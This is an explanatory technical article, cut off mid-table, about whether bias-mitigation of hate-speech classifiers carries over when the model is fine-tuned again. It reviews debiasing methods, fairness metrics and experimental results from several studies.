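# Whether fairness debiasing of a hate-speech classifier survives fine-tuning on a different dataset

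## Hate-speech classifiers, their biases and how they are measured

A hate-speech classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, usually as "hate" or "not hate". Platforms use classifiers to screen more posts than human moderators could read, and researchers use them to measure abuse in large collections of text. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as speech that attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of their identity, such as their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Swearing alone does not meet that definition, though many datasets use broader labels such as "offensive" or "toxic".

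Every hate-speech classifier misses some hateful posts (false negatives) and flags some harmless ones (false positives). The false positives tend to be concentrated in posts that mention a minority group or are written in a minority dialect. Researchers can reduce this imbalance during training, which is called debiasing. But people often train an existing model further on their own data, and they may not be able to repeat the debiasing when they do. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri et al., 2020) reports the central experiments on whether the original debiasing survives this further training.

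### From language model to classifier

The classifiers in those experiments all start from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers developed from Google's BERT. During pretraining, such a model processes huge amounts of ordinary text with some words hidden, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the hidden words well. The pretrained model captures a lot about English, but it has not been trained to separate hate speech from other text.

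*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes how BERT becomes a classifier. The software puts a special marker before the first word and passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers that represent each word, using the words around it. After the last of these layers, the numbers for the marker serve as a summary of the whole text. A simple final layer multiplies that summary by one set of weights to get a score for "hate" and by another to get a score for "not hate", and the higher score determines the label.

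The encoder, *g*, is everything up to the summary, and the classification layer, *h*, is the last step, so the classifier computes *h*(*g*(*x*)) for a text *x*. In the basic version of BERT, the summary consists of 768 numbers, so a two-way classification layer has 1,538 adjustable values, while the encoder has roughly 110 million.

Fine-tuning turns the general model into a classifier. The developer adds a classification layer with random weights, runs posts that people have labelled through the model, compares its output with the labels, and uses an algorithm to adjust both the new layer and the original model to reduce errors. This takes much less time than pretraining. Kennedy and colleagues' models finished after about three passes through the data. Because only 2,027 of their 24,353 training posts from the social network Gab were labelled as hate, they made each hateful post count ten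 times as much as a harmless one.

A team with a few thousand labelled posts could never train a model of this size from nothing, but it can fine-tune one. It could also borrow somebody else's finished classifier. The trouble is that hate-speech classifiers travel badly. In the studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed, some older neural models lost more than 30 points of F1 when researchers tested them on a different dataset from the one in training, and fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30. (F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches.)

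Borrowing a classifier has also become riskier because Perspective API, the free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, closes on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service. They describe how researchers came to depend on a classifier that Jigsaw retrained without notice, and they advise new projects to use open-weight models with clear versions instead.

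A developer who fine-tunes an open model could debias it at the same time, but Jin and colleagues note that this requires an extra training objective, a fairness metric that suits the task, and annotations of sensitive attributes, such as which posts are in African American English. Some methods also need demographic data about users. The developer would need none of this if someone else had already debiased the encoder and the correction survived fine-tuning.

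### How harmless text comes to look hateful

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. This is an example of group identifier bias, in which a classifier flags harmless text more often because the text names a social group.

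Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to skewed word frequencies in their training data, which came from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) reported the same skew in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*. Of the 868 comments that contained "gay", 57.4% were toxic, against 9.6% of comments overall. On data like these, a model makes fewer training errors if it treats the word as evidence of toxicity. BERT can in principle use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a plain statement, but it needs enough harmless examples to learn to do so.

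Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT classifier on Gab posts and estimated how much each word contributed to a hate label. The twenty most influential words included slurs, but also "jews", "muslim", "mexican", "mosques" and "homosexuality". The same kind of model flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, apparently because it contained the word "black".

Much of the skew comes from how people collect the data. Hate speech is rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. A small random sample would contain almost none, so dataset builders search for hateful keywords or collect posts from communities that produce a lot of hate. People in those communities often mention minorities to attack them. De Gibert,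 Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, scored every word in their collection by how much more strongly it was associated with hateful sentences than with harmless ones. "Homosexual" and "homosexuals" were among the top fifteen, along with "scum" and "filth". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) adds two more possible causes, the demographic make-up of the online population and the prejudices of the people who label the posts.

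Labelling matters most for the other bias, dialect bias, in which a classifier flags harmless text more often because it is in African American English. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" in African American English, and it names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran both sentences through Perspective API, which gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

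Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets. They had no record of who wrote the tweets, so they used a detector that estimates from a tweet's vocabulary how likely it is to be in African American English. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (about 0.36). Classifiers trained on the tweets reproduced the pattern. One wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of those in white-aligned English. The other wrongly labelled 26% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

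A collection could contain more real insults in one dialect than in the other, so a correlation of this sort does not prove that the annotators were wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the likely race of the author. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how offensive the African American English tweets could be to anyone was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two. Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from the readers. It may slightly overstate the original misjudgement, because three quarters of the workers were white and, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, people who think about race while they answer may also try not to seem prejudiced.

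Because the two biases have different origins, dialect bias is harder to measure than identifier bias. A researcher can list group identifiers and test how a classifier treats them, but dialect is spread over the whole vocabulary. Where annotators have misread dialect, the labels are also wrong, so a classifier is scored as correct when it flags a harmless tweet that the annotators flagged too.

### Three settings and six datasets

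Jin and colleagues call their procedure upstream bias mitigation (UBM). They fine-tune a language model on a source dataset while debiasing it. They then keep the encoder, replace the classification layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tune both on a target dataset without debiasing. The layer must be replaced when the new task has different labels, and replacing it means that debiasing can carry over only through the encoder.

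The experiments used three settings to test whether debiasing survives fine-tuning. In the mildest, both steps use the same dataset, split randomly into one half for debiasing and one for fine-tuning. A more realistic setting changes the dataset between the two steps, for example from Stormfront posts to Gab posts, or changes the task. In the hardest, a single encoder is corrected for several biases at once, such as group identifier bias and dialect bias.

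| Dataset | Platform and text | Labels | Bias studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus (GHC) | Gab, 27,665 posts | hate, not hate | group identifier |
| Stormfront | white supremacist forum, 9,916 sentences | hate, not hate | group identifier |
| FDCL | Twitter, about 80,000 tweets | hateful, abusive, spam, normal | dialect |
| DWMW | Twitter, 24,802 tweets | hate speech, offensive, neither | dialect |
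| BiasBios | online biographies, about 393,000 | occupation | gender stereotyping |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | news, conversation and web text | which words refer to the same person or thing | gender stereotyping |

Gab is a social network popular with the American far right. In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy (2022) reports that at least three annotators labelled each post for dehumanising and violent speech, among other things. Jin and colleagues merge the categories "human degradation" and "calls for violence" into a single hate label, which covers about 9% of posts.

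De Gibert and colleagues had annotators label the Stormfront text sentence by sentence. A sentence counted as hate only if it was a deliberate attack, targeted a specific group and was motivated by that group's identity. About 11% of sentences met all three conditions. Moving from Stormfront to Gab therefore changes the platform, the length of the texts and the definition of hate together. The political milieu does not change much, so this is a gentler test than moving to a newspaper's comment section, for example.

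The Twitter datasets DWMW and FDCL are named after their creators' initials. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built DWMW from tweets that contained terms from an online lexicon of hate speech. Annotators judged 76% of the tweets offensive and 5% hateful, so harmless tweets are a minority. Founta and colleagues drew 87.5% of the tweets in FDCL at random, and the rest were strongly negative tweets that contained an offensive word. They released about 80,000 tweets, but Jin and colleagues could recover only some 51,500 because users or Twitter had removed the others. Jin and colleagues count hateful, abusive and spam tweets as harmful, so a "harmless" tweet in their dialect experiments is one that annotators found neither offensive nor promotional.

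BiasBios and OntoNotes serve as comparisons from outside hate speech. With BiasBios, a model predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. With OntoNotes, it identifies, for instance, which person in a sentence the word "she" refers to. In both, bias is a difference in performance that follows gender stereotypes.

### Counting false alarms

The basic measure is the false positive rate, which is the percentage of harmless posts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate difference (FPRD) is the gap between the rate for harmless posts tied to a group and the rate for all harmless posts.

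FPRD = false positive rate for the group − overall false positive rate

Take an invented example with 1,000 harmless posts, of which 100 name a certain group. The classifier flags 100 of the 1,000, so the overall rate is 10%. It flags 40 of the 100 that name the group, a rate of 40%. The FPRD is 30 points. (The overall rate includes the group's own posts. Among the other 900, the classifier flags 60, or under 7%, so the contrast with everyone else is slightly larger than the FPRD suggests.)

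A lower FPRD indicates a fairer classifier, but FPRD can also fall because the classifier wrongly flags more posts overall. Suppose a new version of this classifier still flags 40% of the harmless posts that name the group but now flags 35% of all harmless posts. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 5 without benefiting anyone. FPRD also ignores false negatives, so a classifier could miss most of the hate against a group and still have a low FPRD. This is why Jin and colleagues report every bias figure next to F1 or accuracy on the target data.

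The choice of cut-off, the score at which a post counts as hate, also matters. Both Dixon and colleagues and Jin and colleagues use the cut-off at which the percentage of harmless posts wrongly flagged equals the percentage of hateful posts missed. A classifier therefore cannot avoid false alarms on the familiar data by flagging almost nothing. A cut-off that suits Gab posts may still work poorly on newspaper prose.

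Whether a given gap does harm depends on how the classifier is used. If a site deletes every post that scores above the cut-off, people who write about being gay lose their posts. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first, the same bias could get those comments published sooner.

The most direct way to measure FPRD is on held-out posts from the target dataset. For group identifier bias, Jin and colleagues compare the false positive rate on harmless posts that contain any of 25 identifiers with the rate on all harmless posts. The identifiers come from Kennedy and colleagues, who picked them from the words with the most weight in a simple classifier for Gab posts. Because of how it was chosen, the list is not quite a list of vulnerable groups, and it includes "white", "women" and "religion" as well as "muslim", "jewish", "lesbian" and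 "transgender".

This in-domain measure uses real posts of the right kind, but few of them. The GHC test set has 1,344 posts, of which roughly 1,220 are harmless, and only the harmless posts that contain an identifier count towards the group rate. If there were 100 such posts and the classifier flagged 40, chance alone could shift the rate by about ten points in either direction. The problem is worse for dialect, because perhaps 600 of the 3,718 tweets in the DWMW test set are harmless, and only some of those are in African American English. The dialect detector also makes errors, and the labels may carry the bias under study. Jin and colleagues regard the in-domain figures as less reliable than those from larger outside test sets, and they do not report an in-domain FPRD for dialect.

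To build the **identity phrase templates (IPTTS)** test set, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 artificial sentences by inserting identity terms into templates. Half are harmless, such as "I am [identity]", and half are toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]". Unlike in collections of natural posts, every term appears in the same sentences, so if a classifier treats two terms differently, the term is the cause.

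The score is a sum over the identifiers:

IPTTS FPRD = Σ | false positive rate for identifier *z* − overall false positive rate |

Suppose there were only three identifiers, with false positive rates of 40%, 12% and 8%, and an overall rate of 20%. The gaps are 20, 8 and 12 points, so the score is 40, even though no group's rate is 40 points above the overall rate. Two of the three groups are below the overall rate, but their gaps still add to the score. The score also grows with the number of identifiers, so it is only meaningful for comparing models on the same test set. It can't be compared directly with the in-domain FPRD, which is on a different scale.

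Zhang and colleagues warn that a useless classifier can get a perfect result here, because giving every sentence the same label makes all the gaps zero. Jin and colleagues call IPTTS their most reliable measure of group identifier bias because of its size. Its size does reduce random noise, but its 77,000 sentences come from a limited stock of templates, so they are far from 77,000 independent observations. A model could learn to handle "I am" plus an identity while still misclassifying what people write about themselves.

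For the **New York Times (NYT)** set, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 passages from the newspaper, balanced across the 25 identifiers, and assumed that none was hateful except where it quoted somebody. (Jin and colleagues give the size of their version as 25,000 in the main text and 12,500 in the appendix.) Because the set is treated as containing no hate, accuracy on it is 100% minus the false positive rate. Kennedy and colleagues' ordinary BERT classifier for Gab averaged 77.8% accuracy over ten runs, so it flagged more than a fifth of the passages.

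The language is natural, and the set is large enough to give a stable score for any one model. However, a classifier that flags nothing scores 100%. The set also has no passages without identifiers for comparison, so a low score could mean either that the classifier is too quick to flag text containing group names or that it wrongly flags news prose in general.

**Unlabelled tweets in African American English (BROD).** Jin and colleagues drew these 20,000 tweets from a much larger collection that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. The collection lists each tweet as more than 80% likely to be in African American English, and Jin and colleagues treated them all as harmless. Since the test uses no toxicity labels, annotators' misreadings cannot distort it. Jin and colleagues checked a subset by hand and found 93% clearly non-toxic. A classifier that correctly flags a toxic tweet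 among the remaining 7% is marked wrong, so a rise in score from 95% to 98% might not be an improvement. Like the New York Times set, BROD has no comparison group, so it can measure how often a classifier flags this dialect but not the gap between dialects.

### Comparison models

A UBM model's bias score means little on its own, so Jin and colleagues compare it with the scores of three other models. The vanilla model goes straight from pretraining to fine-tuning on the target dataset, without debiasing. The plain transfer model is fine-tuned on the source dataset and then on the target dataset, also without debiasing. The direct debiasing model is debiased while it trains on the target dataset. Jin and colleagues expect direct debiasing to work best in most cases, but it requires the debiasing on target data that UBM aims to avoid.

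Plain transfer is the easiest comparison to forget. A UBM model has had more training than a vanilla model and has processed posts from a second dataset. Either difference could increase or reduce its bias, even without debiasing.

Two further measures are this reference's own calculations from the scores that Jin and colleagues report:

Retained share = (vanilla bias − UBM bias) ÷ (vanilla bias − direct-debiasing bias)

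Gain over plain transfer = plain-transfer bias − UBM bias

Suppose the FPRD is 30 points for the vanilla model, 26 for plain transfer, 18 for UBM and 10 for direct debiasing. UBM improves on the vanilla model by 12 points and direct debiasing by 20, so the retained share is 60%. Of UBM's 12 points, 4 come from the extra round of training and 8, the gain over plain transfer, come from the source debiasing. For the New York Times and BROD sets, where a higher score is better, these formulas use 100 minus the accuracy as the bias.

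The name "retained share" is slightly misleading, because the figure also credits UBM with those 4 points. It exceeds 100% if UBM beats direct debiasing and is negative if UBM does worse than the vanilla model. When direct debiasing has almost no effect, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is meaningless. Most scores are averages over three training runs, and some over six, so a gain of a point or two is often smaller than the variation between runs.

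## Debiasing methods applied to the source dataset

Jin and colleagues used two debiasing methods in the source stage. Explanation regularization penalizes a model for relying on particular words, and adversarial debiasing is meant to remove information about a group or dialect from the encoder's output. Both add a term to the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### Explanation regularization

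Kennedy and colleagues developed this method for group identifier bias. The developer starts with a list of words that should not decide a label by themselves. During training, the software measures how much each listed word in a post adds to the hate score:

φ(*w*, *x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", and the software removes the word *w* by putting a blank in its place. The full loss is then

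loss = ℓ + α Σ φ(*w*, *x*)²

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum runs over the listed words that occur in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Jin and colleagues set α to 0.03 for Gab and Stormfront and to 0.1 for the two Twitter datasets.

As an example with invented scores, the harmless sentence "I am a Muslim" might have an *s* of 2, which falls to −1 without "Muslim". The word's importance is then 3, so the penalty is 0.03 × 3² = 0.27. The classification loss is about 2.13 because the model wrongly classifies the sentence as hateful, so ordinary training would push the score down even without the penalty.

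The penalty matters more on hateful posts. Suppose a post attacking Muslims scores 3 with the word "Muslim" and 0 without it. The model labels the post correctly and the classification loss is only 0.05, so ordinary training would change little and the model would keep relying on that word. But the penalty is again 0.27. If the model relies on the insult instead, so that the post scores 2.8 without "Muslim", the penalty drops to about 0.001 and the label stays correct.

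Kennedy and colleagues also tried the simpler method of deleting the identifiers from every post. Deletion raised a Gab classifier's accuracy on the New York Times passages from 77.8% to 89.8%, but recall fell from 66.8% to 60.1% because some posts are recognizably hateful only if the reader knows whom they attack. A strong penalty (α = 1) gave similar accuracy on the newspaper passages, 90.1%, with recall of 69.4%. The penalized model also relied on different words, with "Muslim" falling 1,855 places in the ranking of influential words and "infection" rising 2,556.

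Those results come from a more elaborate measure of importance than the formula above. It replaces the words around the identifier with alternatives from a language model, measures the change in score each time and takes the average. This isolates the identifier's contribution regardless of context, so the model can still respond to an identifier combined with a hostile phrase. With this measure, each pass through the data takes about four times as long as in ordinary training, compared with two and a half times for the simpler formula, which Jin and colleagues used.

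How well the method works depends on its word list. For group identifiers, Jin and colleagues used the 25 words from Kennedy and colleagues. For dialect, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on the Twitter dataset FDCL. They kept the words that the dialect detector rated more than 60% likely to be African American English, then took the 50 with the largest weights in the classifier. A list like this captures the dialect's vocabulary but not its grammar.

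The in-domain and New York Times tests also use the 25 words on the identifier list that the penalty targets, so a good score on them doesn't show whether the model has become fairer to groups that the list omits. Evidence from gender bias is somewhat reassuring. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, penalized reliance on five pronouns, measured bias with 222 words for each gender, and found that using such a short list made little difference. But language models represent "he" and "man" similarly, and it is less obvious that penalizing reliance on "Muslim" would make a model fairer to Sikhs.

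*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a model's attention, the mechanism that weights some words above others, to match the words people marked as reasons for a label. This newer method doesn't use a list of forbidden words.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing needs no word list, but it does need a sensitive attribute *a* for each training text, such as its dialect. The developer attaches a second classification layer, the adversary, to the encoder. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder so that the hate-speech layer succeeds and the adversary fails:

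min over *g*, *h* · max over *h*_adv · [ ℓ − ℓ_adv( *h*_adv(*g*(*x*)), *a* ) ]

As before, *g* is the encoder and *h* is the hate-speech layer. *h*_adv is the adversary, and ℓ_adv is its prediction error. Jin and colleagues print a plus sign before ℓ_adv, but the procedure they describe requires a minus. If the adversary gives the correct dialect a probability of 90%, its error is about 0.11. If it gives 50%, which is no better than guessing, its error is 0.69. Because this error is subtracted from the encoder's loss, the encoder does better when its output contains no information about dialect.

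In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (dated December 2020 but not posted online until 2025), Iftimie and Zinn compared two ways of training the encoder against the adversary. In the alternating version, they first trained the encoder and hate-speech layer normally. They then froze the encoder and trained the adversary, before freezing the adversary and training the encoder to push the adversary's predictions towards 50%. They repeated these last two steps for ten rounds. In the other version, they trained everything at once and reversed the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reached the encoder, which trained the encoder to be less useful to the adversary.

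An adversary can fail even when the encoder still holds dialect information. In one of Iftimie and Zinn's experiments, the adversary's final accuracy, averaged over the two dialects, was only 26% or 28%, depending on the version, while guessing would give 50%. Reversing its answers would make them right more than 70% of the time, so the encoder had defeated that adversary without losing the dialect information. This is a concern for transfer because the new classification layer in the target stage could pick that information up again.

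### Zeroing the embeddings

Jin and colleagues also tested a much cruder approach. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word. Before fine-tuning, the researchers set the embeddings of the listed words to zero. "Muslim", "gay" and "white" then all start with the same embedding, and the model loses whatever associations pretraining had stored in the original ones.

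The approach leaves the loss function unchanged and takes almost no extra computing time. However, it erases useful associations along with harmful ones, and it can't be used when the task depends on the listed words, as when a model has to work out whom "she" refers to.

### How much bias the methods remove

The table shows Jin and colleagues' results for debiasing directly on a dataset, before any transfer. "Outside accuracy" is accuracy on New York Times passages for Gab and Stormfront, and on unlabelled tweets in African American English (BROD) for the Twitter datasets. For FDCL, they trained the models on half of the dataset.

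| Dataset and method | F1 or accuracy (higher is better) | In-domain FPRD (lower is better) | IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | Outside accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, no debiasing | 49.60 | 46.43 | 20.01 | 72.08 |
| Gab, embedding zeroing | 43.76 | 38.31 | 11.95 | 83.21 |
| Gab, explanation regularization | 43.37 | 29.29 | 4.20 | 81.22 |
| Stormfront, no debiasing | 53.74 | 18.09 | 11.51 | 73.06 |
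| Stormfront, embedding zeroing | 49.97 | 18.80 | 8.20 | 70.15 |
| Stormfront, explanation regularization | 51.53 | 13.43 | 3.80 | 83.73 |
| DWMW, no debiasing | 91.46 | – | – | 78.77 |
| DWMW, embedding zeroing | 90.59 | – | – | 62.37 |
| DWMW, explanation regularization | 91.38 | – | – | 76.61 |
| DWMW, adversarial debiasing | 91.11 | – | – | 77.53 |
| FDCL (half), no debiasing | 75.72 | – | – | 73.57 |
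| FDCL (half), explanation regularization | 77.30 | – | – | 76.72 |
| FDCL (half), adversarial debiasing | 75.28 | – | – | 77.12 |

Explanation regularization clearly reduces bias related to group identifiers. On Gab, it removes about four fifths of the bias on the template sentences, far more than the variation between training runs. On real Gab posts, it removes a little over a third, leaving a large gap of 29 points. The improvement on newspaper passages is less certain because accuracy varied by 7 to 11 points between runs.

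The Gab model also loses six points of F1, so part of the gain in fairness comes with worse hate-speech detection. The loss may not always be this large. When Jin and colleagues trained on half of the Gab data, explanation regularization cut the template bias from 21.50 to 4.82 and barely changed F1, though F1 was only about 38 to begin with.

Embedding zeroing lowers F1 on Gab as much but removes less bias on the template sentences and on real posts. On DWMW it increases bias, raising the share of tweets in African American English that the classifier flags from 21% to 38%.

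Adversarial debiasing is missing from the Gab and Stormfront rows because Jin and colleagues found that it produced degenerate classifiers, which could no longer tell hate speech from other posts. A likely reason is that hate speech by definition attacks people for their identity, so an encoder trained to remove information about whether a post names a group must also remove much of what makes the post hateful.

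The dialect results are weaker throughout. On DWMW, both main methods slightly increased the share of harmless tweets flagged. On FDCL, both reduced it by about three points, from 26% to 23%. An encoder debiased for dialect on FDCL therefore has a small correction to pass on, compared with the substantial one from debiasing on Gab.

The mix of labels in the training data may explain some of this. Iftimie and Zinn trained on the same tweets as FDCL, with equal numbers in African American and white-aligned English. They first kept each dialect's own mix of labels, so more of the African American English tweets were labeled "abusive" and more of the white-aligned ones "normal". Debiasing barely changed the sum of three gaps between the dialects, which went from 0.305 to 0.288 with one version of the method and to 0.312 with the other. When they gave both dialects the same mix of labels, debiasing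 lowered the sum from 0.307 to about 0.25 with either version.

Iftimie and Zinn concluded that debiasing works best on balanced data, but the three gaps they measured don't all support this. The one closest to a false positive gap is the difference in how often the model correctly labels normal tweets. It shrank from 18.6 points to 16.2 or 13.5 on the unbalanced data and from 19.9 to 15.0 or 13.5 on the balanced data, so the reductions were not very different. When they merged the four labels into two, which is closer to how most hate-speech classifiers work, debiasing made almost no difference to the model trained on balanced data.

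### Debiasing the model or correcting the labels

Annotators may have wrongly labelled harmless tweets in African American English as abusive. Every method so far still trains the model on those labels while trying to keep it from learning one of the patterns in them. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested whether correcting the labels would work better.

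They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the non-spam tweets from FDCL, of which 32,000 were toxic and 54,000 harmless. They sorted suspect words into three groups: neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", slurs and other potentially offensive identity terms, and swear words that don't refer to a group. They then compared two families of debiasing methods.

One family of methods trains two models together. A simple model receives only the suspect features, such as counts of swear words or the estimated dialect, while the full model receives the whole tweet. Because the simple model already accounts for what the suspect features predict, training encourages the full model to learn from other features. The developer discards the simple model after training.

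The other family of methods filters the training data and keeps a third of it. One filter drops tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that a model can classify them using shortcuts. Another tracks a model's predictions during training and sorts tweets by how confident and how steady those predictions are. The developer can train only on the "hard" tweets, for which the model had little confidence in the correct label.

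The paired models reduced the false positive rate on harmless tweets containing swear words from 64.7% to about 44%, though overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to around 90%. But they raised the rate for neutral identity terms, the category closest to group identifier bias, from 10.2% to 14.0% when the simple model used swear words and to 11.2% when it used all three groups of words. Training on the hard tweets cut it to 6.3% with no loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues could not build a simple model around identity terms alone because those terms occurred in only 4% of training tweets and predicted the label poorly.

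(The paired models also appear to cut false positives on slurs, from 85.7% to 71.4%. The percentages fit a test set with only about 14 harmless tweets of this kind, in which case the improvement is two tweets.)

To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic. Three of the authors checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

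| Training | False positive rate on African American English | Flagged tweets, African American minus white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Paired models, dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hard tweets only | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The last column uses a separate set of 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race. Those tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups of authors are equally likely to write toxic tweets. It is still the more informative column because it does not depend on the dialect detector or on labels that may be biased. Training on hard tweets nearly matched relabelling on the first measure but barely helped self-identified Black authors.

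Relabelling reduced F1 by less than a point, and the true drop may be smaller, since the test set contains the same kind of labelling errors. Zhou and colleagues still advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice, because its training data probably contained little African American English and it can introduce toxic language into its translations. They recommend human translators and annotators who know the dialect.

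They also tried the paired models on DWMW, with little success, which they attribute to how its tweets were collected. The dataset has so few harmless examples that a model has little from which to learn that a word or dialect is harmless.

### Swapping the group names

Counterfactual data augmentation creates the missing examples by copying a training sentence, replacing one group term with another and keeping the label, so that "My neighbour is Muslim" also appears as "My neighbour is Christian". If every group appears in the same sentences with the same labels, group names no longer help predict the label. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package of fairness methods, distinguishes a two-sided version that keeps both sentences from a one-sided version that discards the original. The groups swapped in also have to be relevant to hate speech in the society concerned. *Towards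 Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, treats Sikhs as irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with five others, including rebalancing the data and changing how the model distributes its attention. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and measured bias by race, gender and religion. Their measures included individual unfairness, which is how much swapping the group term in a sentence changes the model's confidence in its answer, and the gap in false positive rates between groups.

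Counterfactual augmentation was the best method for reducing individual unfairness. It lowered the score in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and type of bias, for instance from 3.17 to 0.50 for race with BERT on Civil Comments. This is partly because the method trains on swapped sentences, which are also used to measure individual unfairness.

The results are the opposite for false positives, the measure closest to FPRD. Counterfactual augmentation widened the gap for race in all eight comparisons. With BERT on Civil Comments, the gap grew from 0.5 points to 5.9.

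Both results can be true, because real comments about different groups differ in more than the group's name. A swap test changes only the name, so it measures only the name's effect, while the false positive gap also depends on the rest of the comment. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a large language model used as a hate-speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which appeared in the test sentences for only some groups. Such gaps shrank towards zero when the wording was held constant. A developer who cares about false positives on real posts therefore can't rely on a swap test alone.

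The other methods' results depended heavily on the dataset. One method, which aims to separate causes of toxicity from mere correlations, reduced individual unfairness for gender in every model on Civil Comments but in none on Jigsaw. For religion, it reduced it in every model on Jigsaw but in only one on Civil Comments. A method that worked on one source dataset may therefore correct little bias on another, leaving little correction to transfer.

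Wang and colleagues also tested later variants of explanation regularization that measure a word's importance differently. These penalties consistently narrowed the gaps in missed hate speech, usually with little loss of accuracy. Unlike in most earlier work, they chose the strength of the penalty based on both fairness and accuracy on held-out data, which may explain some of the success. Combining a penalty with counterfactual augmentation reduced individual unfairness for race to 0.001, but they didn't report accuracy for these combinations, and a score near zero means little without it.

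The final experiments used three small open language models, two from the Qwen family and one Llama, without any fine-tuning. Each model was asked whether a comment was toxic. Adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced individual unfairness in all 18 comparisons. For Llama on Civil Comments, it also cut the gap in false positives between religions from 36.8 points to 7.0. Asking the model to imagine a world without bias was less reliable and sometimes increased individual unfairness. Even with the instruction against stereotypes, Llama labelled only 66% of the race-related Civil Comments correctly, compared with 78% for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

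*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar approach, reducing false positives on particular groups with written exceptions that a system learns from examples. Both methods put the correction in the instructions and leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer who fine-tuned the same model on new data without those instructions would lose the correction.

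## Fine-tuning on new data from the same source

Jin and colleagues began with a control experiment, splitting a dataset at random into halves A and B. They debiased RoBERTa-base on A, then fine-tuned it on B with a new classification layer and no debiasing. For comparison, they trained the vanilla and direct debiasing models only on B, and the plain transfer model on A and then B.

The researchers ran this experiment on four datasets, training each stage on about 11,400 Gab posts, 3,900 Stormfront sentences, 20,600 FDCL tweets or 128,000 BiasBios biographies. After the source stage, they kept the version of the model with the best F1 or accuracy on held-out data. In the target stage, they tried two learning rates and again kept the better classifier, without considering fairness in either choice.

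This should be the easiest case for UBM, because both halves of the Gab data have the same platform, annotators and definition of hate. If fine-tuning erased the correction even here, there would be little reason to expect it to survive a change of dataset. A correction that survives fine-tuning on more Gab posts might still fail on posts from another source.

Half B has the same skew as half A, though, so the second round of training rewards the shortcut that the first round penalized. In this respect, the debiasing may be harder to preserve than with a different dataset, which might associate the word "Muslim" with hate less strongly.

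The table shows averages and standard deviations over three training runs. Jin and colleagues used explanation regularization to debias for Gab and Stormfront, and adversarial debiasing for BiasBios. They tried both methods on FDCL.

| Dataset and measure | Vanilla | Plain transfer | UBM | Direct debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, F1 (higher is better) | 37.91 ± 2.5 | 42.41 ± 1.0 | 43.79 ± 1.9 | 38.09 ± 2.7 |
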